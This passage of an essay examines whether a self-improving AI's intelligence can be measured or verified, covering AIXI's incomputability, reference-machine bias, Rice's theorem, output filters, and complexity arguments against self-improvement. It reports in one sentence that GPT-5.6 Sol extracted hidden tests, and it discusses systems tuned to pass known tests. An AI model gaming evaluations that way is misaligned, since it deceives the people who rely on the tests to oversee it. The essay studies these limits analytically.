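No program can calculate in advance how long to search to bring the error below 0.01, then below 0.001, and so on, because Υ would then be computable. The lower bound may stay the same for a billion years and then jump. Since the score cannot exceed 1, the bound can jump by 0.01 or more at most a hundred times, but nobody can know how many such jumps are still to come.

### Comparing two agents

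Self-improvement requires knowing only whether the new version scores higher than the old one. The obvious method is to run both approximations side by side and always name the agent with the higher lower bound. If the new version is better, the method will keep naming it once its lower bound passes the old version's true score, because the old version's lower bound cannot exceed that score.

But nobody knows the old version's true score, so nobody knows when this has happened unless the lead is so large that the unexamined environments could not overturn it. A's lead over B in the earlier example is far too small for that.

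If the two scores are equal, the method may switch between the agents forever. Self-improving programs can produce such ties, because a rewrite that makes the same decisions faster leaves Υ unchanged. A tester who does not care about differences below 0.01 can prevent endless switching by keeping the current verdict until the other agent's lower bound is ahead by more than 0.01. The final verdict can then be wrong only if the true difference is 0.01 or less.

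Incomputability thus rules out a certificate that works in every case, but it allows a procedure that is wrong for a while and right from some point on. Some kind of measurement of Υ is therefore possible, though it is little help to an engineer who has to decide by a deadline whether to keep a change. To guarantee a verdict by then, the environments must be restricted further.

### Building the best agent and scoring a given one

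Some of the strongest incomputability results in this field concern AIXI, the agent with the highest Υ, rather than the measurement of intelligence. Leike and Hutter studied how incomputable AIXI is. They argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

AIXI can be proved incomputable on any reference machine, even if it plans for only a limited number of rounds. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Someone could then write an environment that runs this program, gives no reward while the agent acts as AIXI would, and gives the full reward in every round after the first departure. AIXI would receive no reward there, and the reward it expects from continuing would fall close to zero. But this environment is among AIXI's hypotheses and has predicted every perception correctly, so its weight has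 not fallen. AIXI should therefore expect a reward of at least that weight from departing. Eventually this exceeds what it expects from continuing, so AIXI would depart, and the program cannot have been computing its actions.

Two further difficulties can prevent AIXI from being even limit-computable. First, choosing the best action requires recognising exact ties, and successive guesses about whether two actions are tied may never settle. Second, Hutter's original definition for an infinite future counts only rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, while another gives 0.01 and lets the game continue without further reward. Under that definition, AIXI chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter revise the definition so that every reward counts.

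The table gives their results. Each level above limit-computable requires a more powerful device for answering halting questions.

| Version of AIXI | Always takes a best action | Stays within a chosen margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of rounds | at most one level above limit-computable | limit-computable |
| Infinite future, original definition | at most two levels above | at most one level above, and not limit-computable on some reference machines |
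| Infinite future, revised definition | at most one level above | limit-computable |

Allowing a small margin removes the problem of ties, and the revised definition removes the other problem, so an agent nearly as good as AIXI is limit-computable. Scoring a given agent is easier than computing the actions of either, because the agent's actions are already fixed and the tester doesn't have to find the best one. The score of an ordinary program can therefore be approximated from below, although AIXI's behaviour cannot.

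Incomputability also doesn't prevent ordinary programs from scoring almost as high as AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that for any margin, some computable agent scores within that margin of AIXI. The agent can use a table of what AIXI would do, covering enough early rounds that the later ones hardly affect the score. The table is finite, so a program containing it exists. Filling it in correctly is harder, because there is no general method for telling when the guesses for its entries have reached their final values.

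### What time limits change

A time limit removes the unknown error, all of which comes from waiting for programs that might still do something. Suppose a test lasts 100 rounds and an environment may take 1,000 steps in each. A program can then read at most 100,000 bits of its own code before the test ends, so only finitely many programs can affect the result. In principle, a tester could run them all and calculate the exact score of any agent that is a program. In practice there are far too many to run, so Legg and Veness sampled them.

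Legg and Hutter suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts running time. The two candidates they named were Levin's Kt and the Speed prior, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe based their anytime test on Kt, under which a program of l bits that takes t steps gives its environment a weight of 2^(−l) divided by t.

Dividing by t puts a known limit on the error, as long as the number of rounds is fixed. After the tester runs every program for 1,000 steps, each unfinished program can have at most a thousandth of the weight its length would otherwise give it. Those length-based weights add up to at most 1, so the unfinished programs have a total weight of at most 0.001. Running every program for a million steps lowers the limit to 0.000001.

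Replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Kt, or limiting the number of steps, changes what the score means. For example, an environment might reward the agent for predicting a sequence of digits generated by a very short program that needs a billion steps for each digit. Kolmogorov complexity gives this environment a large weight. Kt divides that weight by a billion, as if the program were 30 bits longer, and a limit of 1,000 steps removes the environment. Legg and Hutter find this fairly natural, since few people would call a short program simple if it took an enormous time to run.

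There is also a physical argument for some limit. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) cites an estimate that the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 elementary operations in its history. An agent could hardly have faced an environment that needed more. But no tester can run anything close to that many operations, and a cap of 1,000 steps excludes many environments that are physically possible.

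Legg and Hutter accepted time limits in tests of intelligence but not in its definition. They criticised a rival measure by W. D. Smith that admits only problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows moderately with problem size. They argued that if some breakthrough let agents solve harder problems as well, those agents would surely be more intelligent.

Leike and Hutter's proof about AIXI points to a related weakness. Under fixed limits on steps and rounds, the best-scoring agent is computable, so someone could write a hostile environment that simulates this agent and rewards only actions it would not take. That environment would need slightly more time than the limit allows, so it would not affect the score, and an agent with the best possible score could still receive no reward in it. A time-limited score is a sound measure of performance in quick environments, with an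 error the tester can state, but it guarantees nothing about slower ones. When better hardware allows a higher limit, as Legg and Veness hoped it would, the tester has to score the old version again before comparing it with the new one.

### The same two agents on another reference machine

Even if somebody could calculate Υ exactly, its weights would still depend on the choice of reference machine, and the mathematics does not single out one machine as the right one.

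On the machine in the earlier example, the environment where A does well has complexity 2 and the one where B does well has complexity 5. Another universal machine may have a shorter program for the second environment than for the first. If it swaps the two complexities, the scores are as follows.

| | First environment, K = 5, weight 1/32 | Second environment, K = 2, weight 1/4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
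| Agent A | earns 0.9, contributes 0.028 | earns 0.1, contributes 0.025 | about 0.053 |
| Agent B | earns 0.6, contributes 0.019 | earns 0.9, contributes 0.225 | about 0.244 |

A led by 0.228 to 0.178 before the swap, and now B is far ahead, although neither agent has changed. Even without a full swap, moving each complexity by one bit, from 2 and 5 to 3 and 4, puts B ahead by 0.131 to 0.119.

The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter, a program that translates between them, so the complexities on two machines never differ by more than a constant c, roughly the length of the longer interpreter. For a file of a billion bits, a difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters. But the formula for Υ uses 2^(−K) as a weight, so each extra bit of K halves it. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates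 that if the weights on each machine are rescaled to add up to 1, changing machines can multiply a weight by up to 4^c. For a 100-bit interpreter, that is about 10^60. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises the same objection to Chollet's formula, in which the "allegedly innocent" constant does not stay a mere constant.

A change of machine affects Solomonoff's method of prediction much less than it affects an intelligence score. The method's starting weights matter only until there is enough evidence to outweigh them, and they change the number of mistakes it makes by at most a constant. In an intelligence score, the weights are part of the final result, so no later evidence corrects them.

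One can at least check how fragile a ranking is. A's advantage is the total weighted reward by which it beats B in the environments where A is ahead, and B's advantage is defined the same way. In the original example, A's advantage is 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.075 and B's is 0.8 × 1/32 = 0.025. If every complexity can shift up or down by as much as c bits, A's advantage may shrink by a factor of 2^c while B's grows by the same factor, so A is sure to stay ahead only if its advantage is more than 4^c times B's. Here it is only three times B's, so a shift of one bit, which allows a factor of four, could reverse the ranking. A successor that gained a lot in many environments and lost very little elsewhere would pass this check for a larger c.

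### Biased machines and the need for some bias

Hibbard showed that a bad choice of universal machine can make the measure depend almost entirely on one environment. For any environment, such as chess against a certain opponent, some universal machine gives it a weight of one half. On that machine, the one-bit program "1" produces the chosen environment, and every ordinary program still works but needs a long row of zeros in front of it. With ten or more zeros, all the other environments together weigh less than 0.001, so Υ is almost exactly half of the agent's reward at chess. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter ranked below a crude table-based learner, could then come close to the top.

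Giving environments equal weight does not help either. Hibbard considered environments with a finite number of internal states, weighted all those with the same number equally, and required that an environment never return to an earlier state during the test. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, a highly intelligent agent and a random one both score 0.5.

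The proof pairs each environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state with an otherwise identical one that gives 0. The agent cannot tell the two apart before it reaches that state, and it never returns there, so whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the other. Hibbard argues that the condition that states never repeat is less artificial than it sounds, because physical processes never exactly repeat. Since learning is useless when the past does not help predict the future, a measure of intelligence has to give some environments more weight than others. Legg and Hutter's measure does this by giving more weight to simple environments, though Hibbard's first result shows that "simple" can mean nearly anything.

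Leike and Hutter's paper on bad priors extends this to AIXI. In one environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. The weights can be chosen so that this environment gets 0.99 of the total. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Conversely, an AIXI built on an unsuitable machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on the original machine. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, and any chosen margin, some machine puts the agent's score within that margin of the maximum.

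They favour such an agent by using a "dogmatic prior", which gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing but gives zero reward forever once the agent acts. An AIXI with this prior acts only if it expects almost no reward from staying idle, so it never learns that acting would not end its rewards. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

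Another of their theorems shows that no change to an AI's behavior does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. A test that covers all these environments therefore cannot avoid weights by accepting only such changes, because it would accept none. Whenever the old and new versions act differently, some environment leads both to the point where they first differ and then rewards only the old version's choice. Even a repair that corrects a single wrong answer does worse in an environment that rewards the wrong answer, so calling it an improvement means treating some environments as more important than others. Yampolskiy's claim that no change is strictly an improvement is too strong for any ordinary test, but the theorem proves it for a test that covers all computable environments.

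### Remedies and their limits

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change with the reference machine. They proposed to admit only simple machines, for instance those with few internal states and symbols, and expected that the choice among these would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. That is plausible but unproven. Vadinský found that the reference machine did affect the results of the AIQ test, though with much simpler agents.

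The physicist Markus Müller looked for a machine that is natural in a mathematical sense. He assumed that the chance of one machine imitating another depends on the length of the interpreter, and asked which machines would come up most often in the long run, but the calculation has no stable answer. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a partial result that limits such a search, which is that a class of natural machines cannot include every possible assignment of weights.

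One could also start from a trusted machine and admit only others that have short interpreters to and from it. Leike and Hutter note that this only moves the problem to the choice of the trusted machine. Their figures also suggest that it would not exclude every bad case. On one dogmatic machine, for example, AIXI sticks to a given behaviour as long as it expects a reward of more than a thousandth. Running the ordinary machine on this one takes only about ten extra bits. In the other direction, the interpreter's length depends mainly on how complicated the behaviour is, so it should be short when the behaviour is doing nothing.

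Even if no machine is naturally right, people could agree on one. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends a minimal machine as a Schelling point, meaning an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. *On a measure of intelligence* likewise allows for a fixed language with as little built-in information as possible. Agreement would give everybody the same ranking of A and B, but that ranking would be no more correct than the one a different agreement would have produced.

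Legg and Veness discuss the choice of machine as a practical matter. A machine that resembles Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would favour agents that handle lists well, and one that resembles the logic language Prolog would favour agents that handle logical rules well. A more elaborate machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that common real-world situations had short programs. Hibbard makes a similar proposal, with environments written in an ordinary numerical language and upper and lower limits on their length. The lower limit keeps a handful of tiny programs from dominating the score. These proposals give up on a neutral measure and instead have the tester choose the world in which the agent is supposed to succeed, much as Majumdar demands.

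Some critics would object even if everyone agreed on a reference machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Hibbard's result on equal weights shows that a measure must give some environments more weight than others, but they need not be the ones with short programs.

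Legg reports that the neuroscientist Peter Dayan suggested another remedy, which is to let the agent keep its memory from one test environment to the next. An intelligent agent would then gradually learn what kinds of environments the reference machine tends to produce. Legg and Veness expect that with this practice AIXI would score highly on any reference machine. More limited agents would benefit less, and the number of practice environments would become another setting that can change the ranking, as trial length did for MC-AIXI.

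## Whether theorems about all programs apply to a particular system

Rice's theorem implies that no program can determine, for every program, whether it is more intelligent than people. This alone does not show that nobody can determine it for a particular system. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a proposal for teaching ethics alongside the theory of computation, lists verifying AI systems' behaviour among the tasks whose guarantees "can never be total" under Rice's theorem. That is correct if a total guarantee means one method that works for all programs, but wrong if it means a guarantee that covers everything one particular system does.

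### One program and all programs

In its response to Alfonseca and colleagues, CSER gives the counterexample of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone who reads the code knows everything the program will do, even though Rice's theorem covers it. CSER compares this with mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement.

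A question about a single program is never undecidable in the technical sense. If the question is whether a given program halts, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. Halting is also decidable for any finite list of programs, because some table contains all the right answers. Finding the right table may be extremely hard, but undecidability theorems do not measure that difficulty.

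In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how many steps a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before it halts, if it starts on a tape of zeros. No program can compute the answer for every n, but *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the answer for five states is 47,176,870. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and it uses Coq, software that checks every step of a proof. The project's members wrote many programs called deciders, and *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes some of them. Each decider recognises one type of endless behaviour and outputs HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. No theorem rules out such a program, because it can output UNKNOWN whenever its method fails.

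CSER adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This is probably true of programs that people write, but hard cases also turn up when nobody designs them. On 30 October 2026, bbchallenge, the online project behind the five-state proof, still listed 608 undecided six-state machines, counting equivalent machines once. One six-state machine, Antihydra, has only a few lines of rules, but determining whether it halts requires solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard question in number theory. Antihydra came out of a search through all six-state machines. Trained neural networks also come out of a search, which selects for performance, not ease of understanding, so CSER's one-line program may be a poor guide to them.

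### Traits that depend on speed

Fox (2024) raises a different objection in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, which is that Rice's theorem may not cover intelligence even when the question is about all machines.

Fox defines a trait as any set of machines, and the machines in the set are those that have the trait. A trait is semantic if, whenever a machine has it, so does every machine that computes the same function. Otherwise it is syntactic. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable. Intelligence is presumably non-trivial, but Fox doubts that it is semantic. If ChatGPT had given the same answers but taken a year over each one, people might well have thought it less intelligent.

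Fox therefore conjectures that every intelligent machine finishes within some computable time limit, which may grow with the length of its input. Any non-trivial trait with such a limit is syntactic, because adding enough useless loops to a machine within the limit produces another that computes the same function but exceeds it. Fox concludes that Alfonseca and colleagues have not shown intelligence to be undecidable, and that the question stays open until somebody defines intelligence more precisely.

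The objection does not affect universal intelligence, which ignores computing time and is therefore semantic. For definitions that do count speed, it removes one proof of undecidability but does not show that the trait is decidable. Many syntactic traits are undecidable, such as having an even number of states and printing 7 for at least one input. Any machine with an odd number of states can be given an unused one without changing what it prints, so a program that could decide this trait could also decide whether an arbitrary machine ever prints 7.

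Fox offers a separate test for syntactic traits, which applies when some machines have the trait along with all their equivalents, and only a finite number of other machines have it. Fox suggests this test might still show that intelligence is undecidable. But it cannot if the conjecture about time limits is right, because every machine would then have equivalents too slow to count as intelligent.

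Whether intelligence is undecidable depends largely on how its definition includes speed. *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2022) builds on a version of Rice's theorem by Asperti that covers properties depending on both the function a program computes and how fast its running time grows with the input. If intelligence depended on only those two things, it would still be undecidable. *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (2013) notes that even for running time alone, no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it stays below some constant.

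A limit fixed in advance can be easier to check. To find out whether a machine always stops within five steps, one can run it on every input of up to five symbols, since it has no time to read more. Gajser (2013) shows in *Verifying whether One-Tape Non-Deterministic Turing Machines Run in Time Cn+D* that one can also check whether a single-tape machine always stays within a limit such as 100n + 1 steps for inputs of length n. Nearly all other questions of this type are undecidable.

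The same contrast appears in tests of intelligence. The earlier proof used a program N that runs an arbitrary program M to the end and then behaves like a highly intelligent program Q. But if a test lasts 100 rounds and allows 1,000 steps per move, the tester can run N and see whether it moves in time. The proof then no longer works, and it is decidable whether a program beats a given human score on this test.

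If the number of rounds is unlimited, the question becomes undecidable again. A modified N could behave like Q in every round, use its spare time to run M one step further, and miss its deadline once M halts. Deciding whether this program always meets its deadlines would solve the halting problem. Making the question decidable therefore requires a limit on the whole test as well as on each move, and the answer then covers only those 100 rounds.

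### Systems built from proved components

Designers can also avoid the general question by building only systems that are easy to judge. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no program can check, for every AI system, whether it is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intend. They propose starting with a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that provably preserve it. This method can produce infinitely many systems, all of which have the property.

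One of their examples is halting. A layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, so it always finishes, and so does any finite stack of layers. Another example is a filter, a program that always halts and checks each output of the network. If the filter rejects an output, the system returns a default output that the filter is known to accept. The combined system therefore never returns a rejected output, however the network works inside.

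A filter works for properties that one can judge one output at a time. Intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is an average of performance over many environments, so no single chess move or sentence reveals it. Combining intelligent components also doesn't always preserve intelligence. Two strong chess programs that take turns choosing moves for the same side may interfere with each other's strategies.

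Trained networks fit the approach poorly for another reason. The architecture guarantees that the network halts, but its abilities depend on weights set by training, often billions of them. A training step adjusts the weights to do better on the training examples, and there is no general proof that this preserves the network's abilities on other tasks. Similarly, Melo and colleagues write that training a model on human preferences gives no provable guarantee of alignment, because the result depends on the training data and may not extend to all inputs.

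Even a valid theorem about a trained component may rarely apply. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tests a certificate about embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. The certificate is sound, but it applies only when a certain inequality holds. In a test on a public set of questions and texts, the inequality held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short queries chosen to be difficult.

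Loops can also remove the guarantee that a system halts. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never produce one, so developers impose a maximum length. But an agent program can call the model repeatedly, so the complete system may still run forever. Melo and colleagues propose a counter, or an equivalent mechanism, that forces the whole system to stop. If the system's inputs are also limited to L bits, there are at most 2^L of them, and someone could in principle check them all.

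### Finite checks that nobody can finish

That check is impossible in practice for a language model. A prompt of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^500 forms, while Hibbard cited an estimate of 10^120 for all the elementary operations in the history of the universe.

Gumbau Mezquita uses this gap to argue against Melo and colleagues. Chess has about 10^44 positions. Working backwards from the final positions would give the correct result of every position, but no computer could complete the calculation. More generally, checking a fixed finite system against a specification can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem. Nobody knows a fast method for any PSPACE-hard problem.

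Like Rice's theorem, PSPACE-hardness doesn't show that a particular system is hard to check. It concerns the worst cases in a class, and a particular system may have structure that allows a shortcut. A finite system can be checked in principle, but whether the check is feasible depends on the system and the property.

A self-improving system may improve by writing and running new programs, which gives the sceptic a better reply to CSER's argument that designers can build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. CSER points out that a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, yet people choose what to work on for reasons. But the system's new programs need not be arbitrary to fall outside the class that its testers know how to judge. A small change may be enough, since methods that settled every five-state machine in the Busy Beaver project could not settle every six-state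 machine.

Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem on self-modification does not apply if designers permit only a small, fixed set of changes, though this limits how much the system can improve itself. Designers can also make the system pause after each change until someone has checked the new version. Each check is then of a fixed program, though it may take too long.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that using a second AI as the checker does not solve the problem, because a weaker checker would have blind spots and an equally capable one would need a checker of its own. The formal version of this argument assumes that every checker also modifies itself, so it does not apply to a checker that its designers leave unchanged, though such a checker may still fall behind the system it judges.

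### Decision, proof and statistical evidence

Rice's theorem and related results rule out a procedure that stops with the right answer for every program. They also limit what an imperfect procedure can achieve. For a broad range of program properties, Baldan and colleagues prove that a checker that always halts and never rejects a program with the property must wrongly accept infinitely many programs without it, though an engineer may never encounter any of them.

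A proof can settle a single case, and the theorems limit such proofs only indirectly. Suppose that a fixed set of axioms that implies nothing false could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. A computer could then decide whether any program halts by running it while searching through all possible proofs, until either the program stopped or a proof turned up that it never would. Because the halting problem is unsolvable, any such set of axioms must leave at least one program that runs forever but cannot be proved to do so from those axioms. This does not show that any particular AI system is such a program, and stronger axioms may settle a case that weaker ones leave open.

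Statistical evidence supports a claim with a known chance of error, given some assumptions about how testers chose the cases. Suppose a tester draws 299 tasks at random from a large collection and a system solves them all. If the system failed on 1% or more of the collection, the chance of this result would be below 5%. To make the same statement about a failure rate of 0.01%, the tester would need about 30,000 tasks, all solved. The calculation requires no knowledge of the system's code, and Rice's theorem does not affect it.

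Probabilistic reasoning about how a program works may also provide good evidence. According to bbchallenge's *BB(6)* (2026), by February all but one of the hardest six-state machines had been classified this way as "probviously" halting or "probviously" non-halting. Most mathematicians would bet that these classifications are right, but the machines follow fixed rules and do not behave randomly, so only a proof would settle whether they halt.

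Gumbau Mezquita objects that a system can pass every test it is given and still fail on every other input. In the paper's example, the first version of a system answers only test 0 correctly, the next version only tests 0 and 1, and so on. If the tester adds one test at each stage in the same order, every version gets full marks but fails on infinitely many other inputs. Gumbau Mezquita does not claim that such a sequence is likely to arise by accident.

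The construction depends on knowing in advance which tests the examiner will use. If the examiner draws tasks at random after the system is fixed, a system that fails on most of them will almost certainly be caught. A system can still fail unnoticed on tasks the examiner rarely or never draws. Keeping tests secret is also difficult, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden tests.

How much the remaining failures matter depends on the claim. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because a safety claim has to rule out those failures. A single violation is likewise enough to break Gumbau Mezquita's safety properties. Rare failures have less effect on a measure of average performance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, failures that carry 0.1% of the weight can lower the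 average by at most 0.001, so a tester can have good evidence that a successor is better on average without being able to guarantee that it never fails.

That evidence applies only to the version tested, and testing more versions makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If 20 versions of a system each had a 1% chance of failing any given task, about one of them could be expected to solve all 299 tasks.

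## What formal measures say about building a more intelligent successor

The theorems so far limit what a tester can learn about a more intelligent successor, but they assume that a system could build one. Some writers argue from formal measures that no program can produce a program more intelligent than itself. If they are right, there is no self-improvement to test for.

### The Kolmogorov complexity argument

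The post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes the best-known version of the argument, by the Twitter user @atroyn. @atroyn defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information. Every predictor is a program, so it has a Kolmogorov complexity, K, which here means the length of the shortest program that behaves the same way. The argument has two premises.

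1. A program that predicts more of the world more accurately must have a higher K.
2. A program cannot output a program whose K is higher than its own.

A self-improving program would have to output a better predictor. The first premise implies that this predictor has a higher K than the program, and the second implies that the program cannot output it.

*Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, opens its list of arguments against recursive self-improvement with the second premise. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* repeats the premise.

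The claim that a program cannot print a program more complex than itself is nearly true. If program p prints program q, then "run p and use what it prints" is a description of q that is longer than p by only a constant c, so K(q) is at most K(p) + c. In a reply on the same list, McCabe (2008) quotes Peter de Blanc's counterexample to the strict version, in which a machine copies itself and adds one to a serial number in the copy's memory. Only finitely many machines are as simple as the first one or simpler, so some copy must be more complex than the first. The earliest such copy was printed by a machine no more complex than the first, so that machine printed something more complex than itself.

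The gain is tiny, however. One can describe the nth copy by describing the first and giving n, which takes at most about 2 log₂ n bits. The millionth copy therefore needs only about 40 bits more than the first, apart from a constant. Yampolskiy reports that Mahoney proved a similar logarithmic limit for self-improving programs in general. The second premise is close enough to true for the argument as long as no randomness or new data enters the system.

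### Why a better predictor need not be more complex

The first premise is much weaker, though it is based on a theorem. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg considers programs that predict the next symbol of a sequence of 0s and 1s. For any such predictor, another program can run it and always output the opposite of its prediction. The predictor then predicts every symbol of the resulting sequence wrongly, yet the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity (K) is at most the predictor's K plus a constant. A predictor that can learn every computable sequence with a K of up to n must therefore have a K of about n.

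This limits a closed system. Leaving constants aside, a program with a K of 1,000 cannot output one that learns every sequence with a K of up to 2,000. But the theorem only covers learning every sequence up to a given complexity. Legg also shows that a trivial program that always predicts 0 can learn some sequences at any level of complexity, such as a million random bits followed by zeros forever.

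A high K also doesn't make a predictor good. A comment under the *Contra Anton* post compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured points and draws straight lines between them. The other stores the ball's starting position and velocity and the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola, so it is simpler and more accurate. *Contra Anton* points out that a bad reasoner can have an enormous K, because describing it means describing exactly how it goes wrong in each case.

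A defender can repair the premise by assuming that the first program is already the shortest one that reaches its level of accuracy. A more accurate program then cannot be shorter, since it would reach that level too. But the first program was written by people or found by a training process, and either is very unlikely to have produced the shortest possible one.

### Go and the cost of ignoring running time

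K leaves out how long even the shortest program takes to run. To show why this matters, another commenter on the post compares two versions of AlphaZero, which learned Go from the rules alone, one after a single game of self-play and the other after 10²⁰ games. Their source code differs only in the few characters that give the number of games, so K is almost the same for both, but only the second version plays Go well.

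The table adds two extreme cases for comparison.

| Go program | K | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|
| Searches every possible continuation to the end of the game | very low | perfect, but far too slow to make a move |
| AlphaZero after one game | low | very weak |
| AlphaZero after a huge number of games | low, plus a few bits | superhuman |
| Picks its moves from a table of a million random bits | about a million bits | very weak |

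In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player of the first kind, but probably not a perfect Go player. The program that plays at random scores highest for intelligence in the table, by the measure used in the argument.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe AlphaZero as a puzzle for information theory. Its trained network takes up megabytes, but the network's Kolmogorov complexity can be no greater than that of the rules and the learning algorithm together, plus a constant, so by this measure it has learned almost nothing. They trace the problem to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. To such an observer, a method and the results of running it for thousands of hours are the same thing. Their own measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that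 an observer with limited computing power can extract from some data.

In one experiment, language models were trained to predict the output of three cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. The models quickly learned everything about the first rule, whose patterns repeat, and nothing about the second, whose output they could not distinguish from randomness. They kept improving on the third as they were given more computation. The three rules are about equally short and took the same amount of computation to run, so computation can create something new to learn but does not always. Epiplexity measures data rather than agents, so it cannot be used to determine which of two Go players is more intelligent.

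Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction that also does not account for time. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along. By the same reasoning, AlphaZero was already a superhuman Go player before its first game. That is true only if "can solve" covers anything the program might do after any amount of further work, and in that sense self-improvement is impossible by definition. Mahoney had the same difficulty with a formal definition of self-improvement. In an exchange with Denis (2008), Mahoney conceded that the definition did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from one that gives better answers when it runs longer.

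### Yudkowsky on closed systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about self-improving AI, had already answered this argument in the essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. Yudkowsky accepts that K cannot increase in a closed system without a source of true randomness, but says this has little to do with what the system can achieve.

The essay describes a hypothetical 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe. Life evolves there, and eventually a civilisation spreads across its galaxies and works on mathematics for trillions of years. Everything in that universe, taken together, has a K of at most about 400 bits. A single human brain has a far higher K, because specifying one particular brain takes a great deal of information, but hardly anyone would call the brain more powerful than the civilisation.

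Yudkowsky also considers a version based on the halting problem. A program that can tell, for all programs up to a certain size, whether they halt must be about that size itself. The theorem gives only a minimum size for such a solver. A larger program may solve nothing extra, and "swallowing a bucket of random bits" also raises K. It therefore does not follow that a system has to increase its K, and so take in information from outside, to solve harder problems.

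The essay concedes that a mind without any input could not, for instance, solve the Busy Beaver problem for machines with 100 states, given that even the proof for five states was a large project. Yudkowsky doubts that observing the outside world would help much with that kind of question.

### New data and upper limits

Real AI systems receive data from outside. The K of a program's output can then be as high as the program's own K plus that of the data, so a terabyte of measurements could raise the limit by up to eight trillion bits. Some knowledge can only come from such data. As a commenter on the *Contra Anton* post says, if nobody tells you how a coin landed, you cannot find out by building a more intelligent successor. Go is unusual in that its rules already determine which moves are best, whereas finding out which drug cures a disease requires outside data.

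*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj et al., 2026) gives a recent version of the complexity argument. It proves that a fixed, closed system cannot produce an endless series of successors that keeps adding information nobody could have derived from the earlier ones. A successor may still be simpler than its predecessor, and outside information is one way to escape the limit. The theorem is therefore about how much new information the whole series contains. It would apply to AlphaZero's successive versions, which got much better at Go without adding any such information.

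Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) sound more pessimistic in their title than in their paper. The title, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, continues with the claim that self-improvement is "not near" without a further ingredient. In the paper, they write that conservation of information sets a ceiling but is not a universal impossibility theorem. Their main objection to training a language model only on its own output is that perfect training would just reproduce the model. To improve, the model needs an independent check on which changes are better, such as an experiment, a proof checker, a measurement of performance or the final score in Go. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites the paper as a reason to distinguish recursive from unbounded self-improvement, since a system may achieve the first without the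 second.

No agent can score higher than AIXI on universal intelligence, Υ. Hutter accepts that, at face value, this limit rules out an intelligence explosion, just as nobody can improve on perfect play in noughts and crosses. But nobody knows how far below the limit people are, and Hutter adds that among very capable agents, even a tiny difference in Υ might decide which of them survives.

### Measuring an agent by the ordinals it knows

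The logician Samuel Alexander makes a different argument, which depends on what an agent knows rather than on how complex it is. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* ranks agents by ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, written ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other whole numbers. The next ordinals are ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, with ω · 2 later and ω · ω much later. For any list of ordinals, there is a smallest ordinal greater than all of them.

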